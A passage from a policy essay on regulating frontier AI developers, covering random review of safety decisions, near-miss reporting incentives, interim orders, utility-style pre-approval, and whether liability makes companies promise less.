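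A commission could probably review every major release, because there are so few frontier developers. It could review a random sample of the smaller decisions that companies make constantly, such as postponing a security fix or restarting a test after an alarm, as OpenAI did on July 7.

Reviewing near misses may discourage companies from reporting them. To avoid this problem, American aviation regulators generally spare pilots a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional violation that did not cause an accident. An AI regulator could similarly reduce the penalty for near misses that developers report and sharply increase it for those they hide. Random review supports such a rule because a company can't be sure that an incident it hides will stay hidden.

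The main burden of review is the time it takes from people who understand the subject. Developers would have to keep records of decisions that may never be reviewed, and their safety staff would spend days answering questions about releases that went well. Reviewing only a small sample of decisions, chosen after they were made, would limit this burden, and managers still wouldn't know in advance which decisions would be reviewed.

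### Acting before the verdict

Interim orders would reduce the harm done while a review is pending. Suppose a review of the June release will take six months, half of the model's total risk falls within that period, and restoring the safeguard for those months would cost the developer $10 million. An order to restore it would avoid an expected $30 million of harm if the May estimate of a 6% risk was right, but only $5 million if the March estimate of 1% was right. The order is worth its cost if reviewers think there is more than a one-in-five chance that the May estimate is correct, so they can act well before they are sure.

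A mistaken order would hurt an innocent developer, which might lose customers it could not win back. The order should therefore expire quickly unless the regulator justifies it at a hearing. It would also need to name a particular safeguard or use of the model, since a court may refuse to enforce a general instruction to be reasonable.

For the riskiest steps, a regulator could require approval in advance. Utility commissions have long experience with this. *Pre-Approval Commitments* (Hempling and Strauss, 2008) defines such an approval as an official declaration that constrains the government's later decisions. A commission can give one when a utility commits to a project, continues it, changes the plans or abandons it. The commission gives up some of its freedom to disallow costs later, so part of the risk moves from shareholders to customers.

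Hempling and Strauss recommend keeping approvals narrow. Approving a nuclear plant as a prudent choice should not commit customers to pay whatever it ends up costing. The commission might cap the cost, attach conditions, and lower the company's allowed return to reflect its lower risk. The commission also needs enough technical staff to understand the proposal, and it should oversee the project without becoming responsible for managing it.

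An approval for an AI model could similarly cover one version, with named safeguards and a stated group of users. If the developer later gave the model new tools or removed a safeguard, it would need another approval or would have to defend the change in a review. The developer would also be held responsible for anything important it knew but left out of its application. Without limits like these, approval could weaken deterrence, because the developer would blame the regulator for whatever followed.

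Prior approval is the only one of these remedies that can stop an irreversible harm before it begins. It also delays careful companies the most, and a regulator that required it for every release would need a very large expert staff. It makes most sense for a few steps, such as releasing the weights of a model that might help someone cause a mass-casualty attack, or giving a model with dangerous hacking abilities broad access to the developer's own systems. Some of these steps happen inside the developer, so approval would have to come before internal use.

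### Would companies promise less?

The most awkward side effect is that review can discourage safety commitments. If a regulator penalizes only broken promises, a company can avoid penalties by making fewer promises or by replacing "will" with "may." Anthropic's and OpenAI's thinner legal documents suggest that companies notice this, although fear of enforcement is at most part of the reason those documents are thinner.

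California's SB 53 only partly removes developers' choice over what to commit to. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would formalize practices many companies already followed. But a developer that writes a modest framework can still be held to less than a competitor that writes an ambitious one.

A duty of reasonable care on all developers would reduce the incentive to avoid making safety commitments. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models without a safeguard that costs $30 million, and only one had promised to use it. If the law punishes only broken promises, only that company is liable, and its competitors learn not to make promises. Under a general duty, both companies would have to justify omitting the safeguard, so staying silent would give no legal protection. The company that made the promise could also add the safeguard with less of a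 competitive disadvantage, because its competitors would be under the same duty.

Anthropic's stock market filing shows how legal duties affect what a company is willing to write. The State of AI predicted that the company's candor about danger would become expensive once it had to describe its risks to investors under legal liability. The company nonetheless devoted more than 90 pages to risk factors, including the possibility that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Securities law requires such disclosures, and investors can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk. Safety promises usually create the opposite incentive, because a company can be punished for breaking a promise but not for declining to make one.

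The comparison has limits, because a company can describe a danger to investors without committing to reduce it. Even under a general duty, companies would have some reason to promise less, since reviewers could hold old promises against them. A regulator could offset this by giving credit to a company that had written down specific limits in advance, tested against them, and explained any change before it needed the change.
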